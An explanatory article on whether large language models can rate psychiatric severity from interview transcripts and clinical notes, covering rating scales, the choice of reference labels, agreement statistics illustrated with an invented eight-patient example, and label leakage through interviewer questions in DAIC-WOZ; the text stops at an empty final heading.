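# Using large language models to rate psychiatric severity from text: agreement with clinicians and the problem of ground-truth labels

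## Psychiatric severity and the scales that measure it

A psychiatric severity rating is a number for how strong a person's symptoms are, whether of depression, past trauma, or psychosis (hallucinations and delusions). Clinicians use these ratings to follow a patient through treatment, and researchers use them to test whether a drug works. Researchers have recently also begun to obtain ratings from large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model receives a text, such as an interview transcript or a clinical note, and returns a score. Researchers then check the score against a label that they treat as the right answer. This label is the reference standard, though many papers call it "ground truth".

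For diabetes, the label could come from a blood sample. Lin (2026) points out in *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient* that depression has no diagnostic blood test, and most other psychiatric conditions also lack a laboratory measure of severity. Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2023), in *The Capability of Large Language Models to Measure Psychiatric Functioning*, trace the difficulty to the fact that psychiatric assessments produce descriptions in words rather than biological values. Somebody therefore has to turn words and behaviour into a number. A trained interviewer does this on a clinician-rated scale, while patients do it themselves on a self-report scale by filling in a questionnaire.

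### The scales

The best-known clinician-rated scale for depression is the Hamilton scale, or HAM-D. *Standardizing the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale* (2001) recounts that Max Hamilton published it in 1960 to measure severity in inpatients already diagnosed with depression. The original version, reprinted in *Hamilton Depression Rating Scale (HDRS)* (2011), has 17 items about the past week. Nine are scored from 0 to 4 and eight from 0 to 2, for a maximum total of 52. A total of 7 or less counts as normal or as remission, and drug trials usually admit only patients who score 20 or more.

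For each item the clinician picks the description that fits best, and several of the descriptions concern what the clinician observes. On depressed mood, a patient who admits to sadness only when asked gets 1 point, one who brings it up unprompted gets 2, and one whose sadness shows in the face, posture, voice or a tendency to weep gets 3. The agitation item ranges from fidgeting to hand-wringing and hair-pulling. On the insight item, a patient who denies being ill at all gets the maximum of 2 points. Because Hamilton based the scale on inpatients, it gives heavy weight to physical symptoms and has no item for oversleeping or overeating. Later versions have between 6 and 29 items, and authors rarely make clear which one they used, so a HAM-D score of 18 may not mean the same thing in two papers.

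Stuart Montgomery and Marie Asberg developed the MADRS, a depression scale, in 1979. According to Strokengine's *Montgomery Asberg Depression Rating Scale (MADRS)*, it is meant to detect change during antidepressant treatment. The clinician scores each of its ten items from 0 to 6 after an interview that moves from broad questions to detailed ones. The first item on the form, *Montgomery and Asberg Depression Rating Scale (MADRS)*, is "apparent sadness", which the clinician judges from speech, facial expression and posture. A patient who looks dispirited but brightens up without difficulty scores 2 on this item.

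The Clinical Global Impression–Severity scale (CGI-S) has a single item, which Busner and Targum (2007) describe in *The Clinical Global Impressions Scale*. The clinician draws on all their experience with this kind of patient to judge "how mentally ill is the patient at this time", from 1 (normal) to 7 (among the most extremely ill). The clinician may consider everything known about the past seven days, including chart notes and reports from relatives, nurses or caseworkers. In one example, a 38-year-old litigation lawyer has been depressed for a month. She wakes too early, weeps, feels guilty and takes no pleasure in things, but she keeps to her normal schedule and nobody at work has noticed. Busner and Targum suggest a 4, "moderately ill", because her symptoms have begun to affect her work and might warrant medication. If they distinctly impaired her work, the score would be 5. Busner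 and Targum add that the seven points have no universally accepted guidelines and that a clinician's "gut" sense may justify a different score. An experienced rater can complete the scale in less than a minute, and much of the reasoning behind the score is not recorded.

For psychosis, researchers often use the Brief Psychiatric Rating Scale (BPRS). The expanded form by Ventura, Green and colleagues (1993) covers 24 symptoms, including suspiciousness and hallucinations, each rated from 1 (not present) to 7 (extremely severe). The instructions in PhenX Toolkit's *Brief Psychiatric Rating Scale (BPRS)* tell the clinician to rate some symptoms from what the patient reports and others from observed behaviour and speech.

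Self-report scales are shorter and need no interviewer. The PHQ-9 (Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams, 2001) covers the nine symptoms that defined depression in the DSM-IV, the American diagnostic manual of the time. Patients rate how often each symptom has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). Totals of 5, 10, 15 and 20 mark the start of mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe depression. Kroenke and colleagues chose these round numbers partly because clinicians could remember them and partly because other cut points did not noticeably change how the score related to patients' functioning. The PHQ-8 omits the question about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. A score of 10 is the usual threshold for a positive screen on both versions.

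The PTSD Checklist, or PCL, measures the severity of post-traumatic stress. In its civilian version, the PCL-C, respondents rate 17 symptoms over the past month from 1 to 5. Its threshold is less settled. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues describe a score of 50 or more as indicative of the disorder but use a threshold of 44.

| Scale | Who scores it | Items | Total | Sample item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
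| HAM-D (17 items) | Clinician | 0–4 or 0–2 | 0–52 | Depressed mood |
| MADRS | Clinician | 10 items, 0–6 | 0–60 | Apparent sadness |
| CGI-S | Clinician | 1 item, 1–7 | 1–7 | How ill the patient is overall |
| BPRS (expanded) | Clinician | 24 items, 1–7 | 24–168 | Hallucinations |
| PHQ-9 | Patient | 9 items, 0–3 | 0–27 | Little interest or pleasure in doing things |
| PHQ-8 | Patient | 8 items, 0–3 | 0–24 | As PHQ-9, without the item on suicidal thoughts |
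| PCL-C | Patient | 17 items, 1–5 | 17–85 | Disturbing dreams of a past experience |

### Severity, screening and diagnosis

A scale total, a screening result and a diagnosis are three different things. Suppose an invented patient, Ruth, fills in the PHQ-9. She reports trouble sleeping and tiredness nearly every day (3 points each) and low mood and loss of interest on more than half the days (2 each). Poor appetite, guilt, poor concentration and restlessness have bothered her on several days (1 each), and she has had no thoughts of suicide (0). Her total is 14.

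Ruth's score of 14 means moderate depression on the severity scale. It is also a positive screen, because it is above 10, so her doctor should look further. But the rule Kroenke and colleagues give for diagnosing major depression with the questionnaire requires at least five of the nine symptoms on more than half the days, including low mood or loss of interest. (Suicidal thoughts count if present at all.) Ruth has four, so she does not qualify. If she had marked six symptoms with a 2 and two with a 1, her total would still be 14, but she would meet the symptom count. Even then, before making the diagnosis, the clinician would have to rule out a physical cause, normal bereavement and a past manic episode, which the score does not cover.

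The gap is also wide in real samples. Kroenke and colleagues had a mental health professional interview 580 primary care patients without knowing their questionnaire results. Of the 103 patients who scored 10 or more, the interviewer judged that 36 had major depression, 34 had a lesser depressive disorder and 33 had no depressive disorder. Papers on language models nevertheless use the three interchangeably. For example, Galatzer-Levy and colleagues treat a PHQ-8 total of 10 or more as a provisional diagnosis of major depression. A model that predicts this label well is predicting whether a person's questionnaire score reaches 10.

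### Why rate severity from text

Measuring severity takes time that clinics do not have. The Hamilton scale takes 20 to 30 minutes, and Busner and Targum already described the ten-minute medication check as the norm in 2007. *Measuring Depression Severity With Clinical Global Impression–Severity Scale Scores From Clinical Notes* (Li, Zirikly and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that fewer than 20% of mental health providers regularly use measurement in their care, and that as few as 5% do so at every session. Clinicians do record how their patients are doing, but in prose. If a model could turn those notes into CGI-S scores, researchers could compare outcomes across large numbers of patients who never took part in a trial, and clinics could track progress without another form. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues consider primary care instead, where most people with a common psychiatric disorder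 first seek help and the staff who screen them often have little psychiatric experience.

The texts differ in who wrote them and for whom. An interview transcript contains the person's own words but also reflects the interviewer's choice of questions. A clinical note is a clinician's account of the patient, so the clinician has already done part of the judging before the model receives it. In a diary or short essay, people describe their days without an interviewer, sometimes prompted by a researcher or an app. An online post is written for strangers, and the researcher may know nothing about its author beyond the account name.

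*Mental Health Disorder Detection Beyond Social Media* (Puspo, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 text datasets from outside social media, including interviews, clinic records, therapy chats, text messages and suicide notes. Of the datasets collected in clinics, 48% consist of interviews and 39% of health records. Depression appears in 33 of the 45 datasets and schizophrenia or first-episode psychosis in only 5, so the evidence on language models as raters is heavily skewed towards depression.

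### Where the right answers come from

The reference standards vary at least as much as the texts. In some studies, a clinician interviews the patient and produces the label by scoring a scale such as the HAM-D or MADRS. The clinician can see the patient's face, hear their voice and ask follow-up questions, while the model usually has only the words. These labels are expensive, and clinicians do not fully agree with one another.

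In other studies, a clinician scores the text without meeting the patient. Li and colleagues had three psychiatrists rate 77 clinical notes on the CGI-S and gave the models the same notes. This allows a fair comparison between the models and the psychiatrists, but it cannot show whether the notes described the patients accurately.

Many studies use a questionnaire filled out by the patient as the ground truth. The patient knows about sleepless nights that never came up in conversation, but, as Puspo and colleagues note, people misremember and may want to appear well. When a model's rating disagrees with the questionnaire, either could therefore be wrong.

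Annotator labels come from people who have only read the text and often have no clinical training. Researchers use them when no clinical label exists, particularly for forum posts, but Puspo and colleagues warn that accuracy can suffer when no trained professional guides the work. Proxy labels take the least effort, because researchers infer them from a sign such as a post in which the author reports having a diagnosis. For one Thai forum dataset in the review, researchers searched for keywords such as "depression". Such labels can separate one group of authors from another, but they do not measure how ill anyone is.

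Even a clinician's label may not be a severity rating. The Italian interview corpus ANDROIDS, described in *When Consistency Becomes Bias* (Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues, 2026), includes clinicians' judgements on 116 people, but these are diagnoses ("depressed" or "control"). Puspo and colleagues found that most of the papers behind the 45 datasets do not explain the choice of labelling tool.

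### The DAIC-WOZ interviews

Many studies in this area use the same set of interviews, the Distress Analysis Interview Corpus – Wizard of Oz (DAIC-WOZ). It belongs to a larger collection, which *The Distress Analysis Interview Corpus of human and computer interviews* (2014) introduced to support the diagnosis of anxiety, depression and post-traumatic stress. DAIC-WOZ contains 189 interviews in English with adults who spoke to "Ellie", an animated character on a screen. The name "Wizard of Oz" refers to the person who controlled the character from another room. Watawana and colleagues report that this operator could choose only from 191 fixed utterances, including general questions about matters such as lifestyle and sleep, expressions of sympathy, and invitations to continue such as "could you tell me more?" The limited repertoire kept the interviews comparable, but it also meant that no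 clinician was there to probe a symptom that a participant mentioned in passing.

Participants completed the PHQ-8 before the interview. By Lin's count, 57 of the 189 (30.2%) scored 10 or more. Participants also have PCL-C scores, so researchers can check whether a supposed depression rating tracks post-traumatic stress just as well. An extended corpus, E-DAIC, adds 86 interviews in which software ran the character without an operator, bringing the total to 275.

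The corpus is popular because researchers can obtain it under a licence agreement, it has manual transcripts, and every participant has a severity score. But that score is self-reported. Lin describes it as a screening criterion, not a diagnosis, and notes that no clinicians rated the transcripts. If a model gives 15 to a participant who reported 6, researchers cannot tell from the questionnaire alone whether the model misjudged the interview or the participant disclosed more aloud than on the form.

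### The first zero-shot ratings

Researchers were trying to detect mental illness in language before large language models existed. The earliest dataset that Puspo and colleagues list, from 2004, consists of essays by college students with scores from depression questionnaires. For years, researchers usually trained a statistical classifier on labelled examples, but these classifiers often failed on texts unlike their training examples. With a large language model, a researcher could skip this training and instead describe the task and request a score, an approach known as zero-shot.

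In August 2023, Galatzer-Levy and colleagues reported an early test of this idea from Google. They used Med-PaLM 2, a language model with extra training on medical material, and gave it only the participant's side of interviews from DAIC-WOZ and its extension. Their instructions were short. They first asked the model whether it was familiar with the PHQ-8 or the PCL-C, then asked it to estimate the participant's score.

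On 145 interviews, the model's PHQ-8 estimates averaged 8.50, against an actual average of 7.94, a difference small enough to be due to chance. With a threshold of 10, the model correctly identified 75% of the people who had screened positive and 82% of those who had not. It did worse on post-traumatic stress. Its PCL-C estimates on 115 interviews averaged almost nine points too high, but it identified only 30% of the people above the threshold.

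In the abstract, Galatzer-Levy and colleagues overstate their result by calling the depression scores "statistically indistinguishable from human clinical raters". The test compared averages, which can match even when individual scores differ. A model that gave every participant an 8 would have passed. The phrase "clinical raters" is also wrong, because the participants rated themselves. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues refer to the corpus scores as "expert ratings", but they also correctly describe both the PHQ-8 and the PCL-C as self-report measures.

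## How agreement is calculated and what each statistic misses

Average scores can match even when individual scores do not, so researchers usually pair the model's score with the reference standard for each patient and summarise the pairs in a statistic. The same ratings can look perfect on one statistic and poor on another.

Suppose a clinician rates eight patients on a depression scale with eight items, each worth 0 to 3 points, so totals run from 0 to 24. Patients who score 10 or more get a referral. Two models then rate the same patients. Model A gives every patient 4 points more than the clinician did. Model B rates half of the patients 2 points too high and the rest 2 points too low.

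| Patient | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 1 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 12 | 17 |
| Model A | 5 | 8 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 16 | 21 |
| Model B | 3 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 11 | 10 | 19 |

The clinician refers two patients (25%). Model A would refer six (75%), so half of its decisions are wrong. Model B would refer three, and its only mistake is patient 6. A clinic that had to use one of these models as it stands should choose Model B, but several common statistics favour Model A.

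### Correlation

The Pearson correlation, *r*, measures how close the pairs of scores come to lying on a straight line. If $x_i$ is the clinician's score for patient $i$, $y_i$ is the model's score, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the two averages, then

$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \, \sum (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

The correlation lies between −1 and 1, and it is high when patients who score above average with one rater also score above average with the other. The formula uses only each score's distance from that rater's own average, so adding 4 points to every score does not change the correlation. The correlation is 1.00 for Model A and 0.92 for Model B.

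Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, warned doctors against using correlation to measure agreement. In one of their examples, halving every reading from a caliper that measures body fat thickness would give numbers that correlate perfectly with the originals but agree with none of them. They add that it would be amazing if two methods designed to measure the same thing were not related, so a statistically significant correlation is weak evidence of agreement. Spearman's correlation, which uses only the patients' rank order, has the same problem.

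Large offsets also occur with real models. In *ADAPTS*, Vail, Cicconet and colleagues (2026) had five language models rate 204 clinical interviews for depression and anxiety. On the Hamilton anxiety scale, Llama Scout 4's scores had a correlation of 0.62 with the clinicians' scores, which many readers would consider respectable, but they were off by 16.6 points on average, on a version of the scale with a maximum of 52.

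### Average error and limits of agreement

That 16.6 is a mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between the two scores regardless of direction:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum |y_i - x_i|$$

The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of a model's errors. It is easy to interpret because it is in points on the scale, so a model with an MAE of 4 is off by 4 points on average. MAE and correlation can rank models differently. When Vail and colleagues used the standard Hamilton depression instructions, Claude Sonnet had the highest correlation of the five models (0.85), but GPT OSS, with a correlation of 0.81, had the smallest average error (3.2 points against 3.6). Some papers also report the root mean square error, which gives more weight to large errors because it squares them before averaging.

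An MAE should be compared with a baseline. Giving all eight invented patients a score of 8, the clinician's average, would produce an MAE of 3.5. This is better than Model A's MAE, even though identical scores do not distinguish between patients.

The MAE also doesn't show the direction of the errors. Bland and Altman recommend reporting the mean difference $\bar{d}$ (the offset) and the standard deviation $s$ of the differences. If the differences are normally distributed, about 95% of them fall between the "limits of agreement", $\bar{d} - 1.96s$ and $\bar{d} + 1.96s$. When they compared two devices that measure how fast people can breathe out, the correlation was 0.94 and the mean difference was only −2 litres per minute, but the limits of agreement were −80 and +76, which they considered unacceptable for clinical use.

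For Model B, the offset is 0 and the limits are about −4 and +4. For Model A, the offset and both limits are 4, because its error never varies. A clinic that knew Model A's offset could subtract 4 from each score and match the clinician exactly, whereas no single subtraction would correct Model B. This is the best argument for caring about correlation. However, the clinic would need clinician scores for some patients to find the offset, and a correlation alone would not reveal that there is one.

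### Kappa

Raters can agree by luck, particularly if they both use the same category most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed share of agreements and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each category, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On the decision to refer, Model A agrees with the clinician on 50% of patients when chance alone would give 37.5%, so its kappa is 0.20, compared with 0.71 for Model B.

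Plain kappa treats every disagreement as equally serious. This makes little sense for severity, where giving a 5 instead of a 4 is a smaller mistake than giving a 7 instead of a 2. Weighted kappa penalises disagreements by their size, often by the square of the distance:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the average squared difference between the two raters' scores for the same patient. $D_e$ is the average squared difference across all pairings of a clinician score with a model score, regardless of patient. On the totals, Model A has $D_o = 16$ and $D_e = 58$, which gives a weighted kappa of 0.72. Model B has $D_o = 4$ and $D_e = 47$, which gives 0.91. Kappa depends on the weights, so a paper should state which ones it used.

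Kappa depends heavily on how common a symptom is. Suppose two raters agree on whether a symptom is present in 94 of 100 patients, and each rater alone reports it in three of the other six. If each rater finds the symptom in 50 patients overall, kappa is 0.88. If each finds it in only 5, kappa is 0.37. Quarfoot and Levine, in *How Robust Are Multirater Interrater Reliability Indices to Changes in Frequency Distribution?*, describe similar limitations in the versions of kappa for three or more raters. A low kappa for a rare symptom such as hallucinations may therefore reflect its rarity as much as poor rating.

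### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between patients. *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) describes ten forms of the ICC, which can give different results on the same data. The choices that matter most for language models are whether a constant offset counts as an error and whether the ICC describes one rating or an average of several.

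ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, write the formulas in terms of variances. Let $\sigma^2_s$ be the variance between patients, $\sigma^2_r$ the variance between the raters' average levels, and $\sigma^2_e$ everything left over. For a single rating,

$$\text{ICC}_{\text{consistency}} = \frac{\sigma^2_s}{\sigma^2_s + \sigma^2_e} \qquad \text{ICC}_{\text{agreement}} = \frac{\sigma^2_s}{\sigma^2_s + \sigma^2_r + \sigma^2_e}$$

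The consistency form leaves out $\sigma^2_r$, so rating every patient 4 points too high does not lower it. In the example, the variance between patients is 24. The clinician's average is 8 and Model A's is 12, so the variance between raters is 8. The residual variance is 0 because Model A's offset is the same for every patient. Model A therefore has a consistency ICC of 24/24 = 1.00 and an absolute-agreement ICC of 24/32 = 0.75. Model B's values are 0.91 and 0.92, respectively.

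Papers often label the single-rating consistency form ICC(3,1) and the absolute-agreement form ICC(2,1). According to ten Hove and colleagues, absolute agreement is the right choice when someone will compare the score with a fixed criterion, such as a threshold of 10. Consistency is enough when only the differences between patients matter, as in a study of whether severity correlates with sleep. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both, because a consistency ICC well above the absolute-agreement ICC is a sign of systematic bias. For Llama Scout 4 on the anxiety scale, Vail and colleagues found a consistency ICC of 0.62 and an absolute-agreement ICC of 0.21.

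Pearson correlations and absolute-agreement ICCs are easy to mix up. The abstract of *ADAPTS* gives an absolute agreement of 0.877 for depression ratings made with extra scoring instructions. In the results for all 204 interviews, 0.877 is a Pearson correlation, and the highest absolute-agreement ICC with those instructions is 0.844.

Koo and Li suggest calling an ICC below 0.5 poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good and above 0.9 excellent. Model A's absolute-agreement ICC is on the border of "good", even though half of its referral decisions are wrong. These labels are rules of thumb and cannot replace checking the decisions.

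### One rating or an average

An average of several ratings is more reliable than one rating, because random errors partly cancel out. The ICC for an average of $k$ ratings therefore divides the error by $k$. With two raters and a single-rating consistency ICC of $\rho$, the formula becomes

$$\text{ICC}(3,k) = \frac{\rho}{\rho + (1-\rho)/2} = \frac{2\rho}{1+\rho}$$

This raises every value between 0 and 1. A single-rating ICC of 0.30 becomes 0.46, and 0.58 becomes 0.73.

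In *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity in Patients At Risk*, Chen, Horga and Escola (2025) used OpenAI's o3-mini to rate interviews with people at high risk of schizophrenia on the 24-item BPRS. On 374 English transcripts of a semi-structured interview called PSYCHS, the model's total scores had a correlation of 0.58 with the clinicians' totals. The abstract reports an ICC of 0.73. When two raters' scores vary equally widely, the single-rating consistency ICC equals the Pearson correlation, and a single-rating ICC of 0.58 corresponds to an ICC of 0.73 for the average of two ratings. The two reported figures therefore probably express nearly the same result.

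Chen and colleagues chose the averaged form because they expect users to average several model ratings of the same transcript. But the two raters in their calculation are the clinician and the model, so the 0.73 applies to the average of a clinician's score and a model's score. A clinic that used the model in place of the clinician would not have that average. Averaging several model ratings would reduce random variation but not the errors the model repeats on every run. Ten Hove and colleagues advise using the single-rating form whenever one rater will provide the score in practice.

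The choice of ICC form also affects the comparison with humans. Chen and colleagues compare their 0.73 with an ICC of 0.70 between human raters, published by Hafkenscheid and colleagues in 1993. They acknowledge that the 1993 paper doesn't specify which form it used. If the 0.70 is for single ratings, the comparable figure for the model is about 0.58, and the model is clearly worse. If the 0.70 is for an average of two raters, the human single-rating figure is about 0.54, and the model is about as good.

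### AUC

When the reference standard is a yes-or-no label, such as a total of 10 or more, many papers report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with a positive label gets a higher score from the model than a randomly chosen patient with a negative one:

$$\text{AUC} = P(y_{\text{positive}} > y_{\text{negative}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(y_{\text{positive}} = y_{\text{negative}})$$

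An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the example, two positive and six negative patients make 12 pairs of one positive and one negative patient. Model A puts all 12 in the right order, for an AUC of 1.00. Model B puts 11 in the right order, for an AUC of 0.92. Its one error is giving patient 6 a higher score than patient 7.

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it is the same however many people a model flags. Lin found that two models with AUCs of 0.81 and 0.80 would flag 24 and 80 of every 100 people, respectively. To see this difference, a reader needs figures at the threshold a clinic would use. Sensitivity is the share of positive patients the model flags, and specificity is the share of negative patients it does not flag. Both invented models have a sensitivity of 100%, but specificity is 33% for Model A and 83% for Model B.

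| Statistic | Model A (always +4) | Model B (+2 or −2) |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| ICC, consistency, single rating | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| AUC | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| ICC, absolute agreement, single rating | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Weighted kappa (squared distances) | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Mean absolute error | 4 | 2 |
| Totals within one point | 0% | 0% |
| Patients at or above 10 (clinician: 25%) | 75% | 38% |
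| Correct referral decisions | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

### Agreement within one point

Agreement within one point is the share of ratings for which $|y_i - x_i| \le 1$. Researchers mostly apply it to single items, where it can greatly overstate agreement. Suppose Model A's 4 extra points come from rating four of the eight items one point too high. All of its item ratings are then within one point of the clinician's, although every total is 4 points too high.

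The measure also makes a model look better than it is when most patients do not have the symptom. Suppose the clinician's scores for agitation in the eight patients are 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 3. A rule that ignores the interviews and always gives 0, the most common score, is within one point for seven of the eight (88%). But it misses the only severely agitated patient, and its kappa is 0.

Chen and colleagues use agreement within one point, which they call concordance, as a main result. Its median across BPRS items was 0.84 on the PSYCHS interviews, close to the 0.83 that Hafkenscheid and colleagues found for human raters. However, the patients in Chen's study had few severe symptoms. Their average total was 38 over 24 items that each start at 1, so the average item score was only about 0.58 above the minimum. A score of 4 or more is at least 3 points above the minimum, so at most about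 19% of the ratings (0.58 divided by 3) can be that high. The other 81% or more must be 1, 2 or 3, and always rating 2 would be within one point on all of them. Always rating 1, the score for an absent symptom, would be within one point on at least 71% of all ratings.

These figures are minimums over all ratings and 0.84 is a median across items, so they are not exactly comparable. The minimums still show that a rater who learned nothing from the interviews could come close to 0.84.

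In "open" interviews, which have no fixed list of symptoms to cover, the model's totals were about 10 points too low on average. The correlation fell from 0.58 to 0.39, but the median concordance rose to 0.88. Concordance can be high despite this error because 10 points over 24 items is about 0.4 points per item, which mostly fits within the tolerance, and because a model that rates too low will often land near the most common score.

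### The spread of severity in the sample

Correlation and the ICC also depend on which patients are in the study. If a study included only patients 3 to 6, whom the clinician scored between 6 and 9, Model B's correlation would fall from 0.92 to 0.49 and its consistency ICC from 0.91 to 0.38. Model A's absolute-agreement ICC would fall from 0.75 to 0.17. Neither model is less accurate for these four patients, and Model B is 2 points off for every patient in either case. The ICCs and correlation fall because the four patients differ less from one another, so the same errors make up more of the variation in scores.

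Bland and Altman saw a milder version of this with their breathing meters. The correlation was 0.94 overall, but 0.88 among people with readings below 500 litres per minute and 0.90 among those with higher readings. They call it absurd to conclude that the meters agree worse in both halves than in the whole group.

A study that mixes healthy volunteers with severely depressed inpatients will tend to report higher correlations than one in an ordinary outpatient clinic, even if the model makes errors of the same size, because severity varies more in the mixed sample. The people in Chen and colleagues' sample were at risk of schizophrenia and mostly had mild symptoms, so the same model might reach a higher correlation in a sample that included people with acute psychosis. Koo and Li recommend at least 30 varied subjects for a reliability study and warn that a low ICC can result from too little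 variation between subjects.

The mean absolute error (MAE) has the opposite problem, since a small value in a narrow sample may mean only that the patients had similar scores. Among patients 3 to 6, rating everyone an 8 gives an MAE of 1, which is lower than either model's.

### Figures to look for in a study

No single number is enough to judge a model as a rater. A reader should look for the following:

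- The mean and standard deviation of both sets of scores. These show the offset and how much the patients differed.
- The limits of agreement, compared with a difference that would matter clinically. Bland and Altman say that researchers should ideally set this difference in advance.
- The single-rating ICC for both consistency and absolute agreement. If a paper gives only "ICC = 0.73", the figure could mean several things.
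- The number of patients above the threshold according to each rater, with sensitivity and specificity.
- The MAE of a rule that gives everyone the average score, and the agreement within one point of a rule that always gives the commonest score.
- Confidence intervals. Bland and Altman's lower limit of −80 came from 17 people, and its 95% interval ran from −114 to −45.

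## What the text reveals and what it leaves out

A model can score well on all of these measures without assessing anyone's symptoms. It rates a written record that an interviewer or clinician helped to shape. Some of their choices reveal the answer, a problem researchers call leakage, and others leave out information that the scale requires.

### The interviewer's questions

An interviewer's questions can leak the participant's label. In some DAIC-WOZ interviews, the interviewer, Ellie, asks whether the participant has ever been diagnosed with depression. If they say yes, she may ask how long ago that was, whether they still go to therapy, and why they stopped. People with a history of depression are more likely to score 10 or more on the PHQ-8, so these follow-up questions appear more often in interviews with a positive label. A classifier trained on the interviews can learn to predict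 the label from the questions without using the participant's answers.

Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, tested this by deleting one side of the conversation. They trained two kinds of classifier on 107 interviews, once with only the participants' words and once with only Ellie's, and evaluated them on 35 others. One was Longformer, an older type of language model for long documents. The other was a graph network that learns which words go with which group. Their measure was the F1 score,

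$$F_1 = \frac{2TP}{2TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of depressed people the classifier flags, $FP$ the number of other people it flags, and $FN$ the number of depressed people it misses. A perfect classifier scores 1.

Longformer's F1, averaged over the depressed and non-depressed groups, was 0.72 with the participants' words and 0.84 with Ellie's. The graph network scored 0.85 and 0.88. These differences amount to only a few people, since the scores work out to nine mistakes with the participants' words and five with Ellie's for Longformer, and five and four for the graph network.

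Where the leak occurs in the interview is stronger evidence. Longformer scored 0.84 with all of the interviewer Ellie's lines and with only the second half, but 0.60 with only the first half. Ellie asks about past mental health problems in the second half. In one interview, the graph network relied on four of her questions, including how long ago the participant, who had been diagnosed at about age ten, received the diagnosis. The PHQ-8 covers the past two weeks, so the network was using a sign of the person's history to predict their current symptoms.

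Watawana and colleagues repeated the experiment on two more sets of interviews and on test interviews that the earlier study had not used. The table gives their F1 scores for the depressed group.

| Interviews | Classifier | Participant's words only | Interviewer's words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANDROIDS (cross-validation) | Longformer | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| ANDROIDS (cross-validation) | Graph network | 0.95 | 0.97 |
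| DAIC-WOZ (development) | Longformer | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| DAIC-WOZ (development) | Graph network | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| E-DAIC (development) | Longformer | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| E-DAIC (development) | Graph network | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| DAIC-WOZ (test) | Longformer | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| DAIC-WOZ (test) | Graph network | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| E-DAIC (test) | Longformer | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| E-DAIC (test) | Graph network | 0.47 | 0.33 |

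On the development interviews, classifiers usually did better with the interviewer's words than with the participant's. But Watawana and colleagues also used those interviews to choose the best version of each classifier, which inflates the scores. On the test interviews, classifiers using the participant's words were better at identifying the depressed group in three of four comparisons. Averages over both groups look more favourable to the interviewer's words, and Watawana and colleagues conclude from them that the bias mostly persists. A fairer reading is that the interviewer's questions carry information about the label, but how much a classifier gains from them varies a lot.

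The near-perfect ANDROIDS result is striking because the interviewers had been told to say as little as possible. The graph network used questions about family, work and the past week, though it is unclear why the questions differed between the groups. Transcription may have contributed, since the software used for ANDROIDS and E-DAIC transcribed the gaps between the participant's turns as interviewer speech. In one E-DAIC excerpt, the interviewer supposedly says "Thanks for watching!"

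All these classifiers learned from labelled interviews. Ishikawa and Duke (2026), in *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks*, argue that a language model without such training cannot have learned this shortcut, because nobody has shown it which questions go with which label. That is true of arbitrary patterns, such as the order of the questions, but a language model can still infer from "how long ago were you diagnosed" that the participant has a diagnosis. The leak does seem to be smaller without training, since Lin found a median AUC of 0.59 from the interviewer's speech alone.

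### Opinions in clinical notes

A clinical note can reveal more than an interview because it may state the clinician's conclusion. For example, a psychiatrist might describe a patient's sleep, mood and work, then end the note with "severe depression, worse than last month". If a model rates this patient 6 on the CGI-S, it may have based the score on the symptoms or just converted the word "severe" into a number.

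Turning the treating psychiatrist's words into numbers is enough for a researcher who wants to recover such opinions from thousands of old notes, but it is useless to a clinic that wants a second opinion, because the model would be repeating the first. Agreement with other psychiatrists can't show whether the model is doing more than this if they have also read the treating psychiatrist's opinion. They could have done so in the study by Li and colleagues, which removed only identifying details from the notes.

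*EarlyDx* (2026), a benchmark for diagnoses in emergency departments, divides the correct diagnoses into those that appear word for word in the model's input (43%) and those that the model has to infer. Models without extra training found 37% to 65% of the stated diagnoses. Of the unstated ones, general-purpose models found 9% to 31% and medical models only 3% to 6%, but a small model with further training found 56%. These are diagnoses from general medicine, but researchers could divide psychiatric notes in the same way, according to whether the author states the severity of the illness (mild, moderate or severe).

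A clinician's judgement also enters the note through the mental status examination, the psychiatric counterpart of a physical examination. Oyesanya and Correll (2026) explain in *From observation to evidence* that it consists mostly of signs the clinician observes, such as grooming, movement and facial expression, rather than symptoms the patient reports. It can therefore supply information that a transcript lacks. But some of its findings need interpretation. Poor hygiene may reflect a loss of motivation caused by the illness in a patient with schizophrenia, but it may not in someone with no other sign of mental illness. Li and colleagues traced some of their model's overestimates to one or two findings from this examination that outweighed a milder overall picture.

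### Copied text

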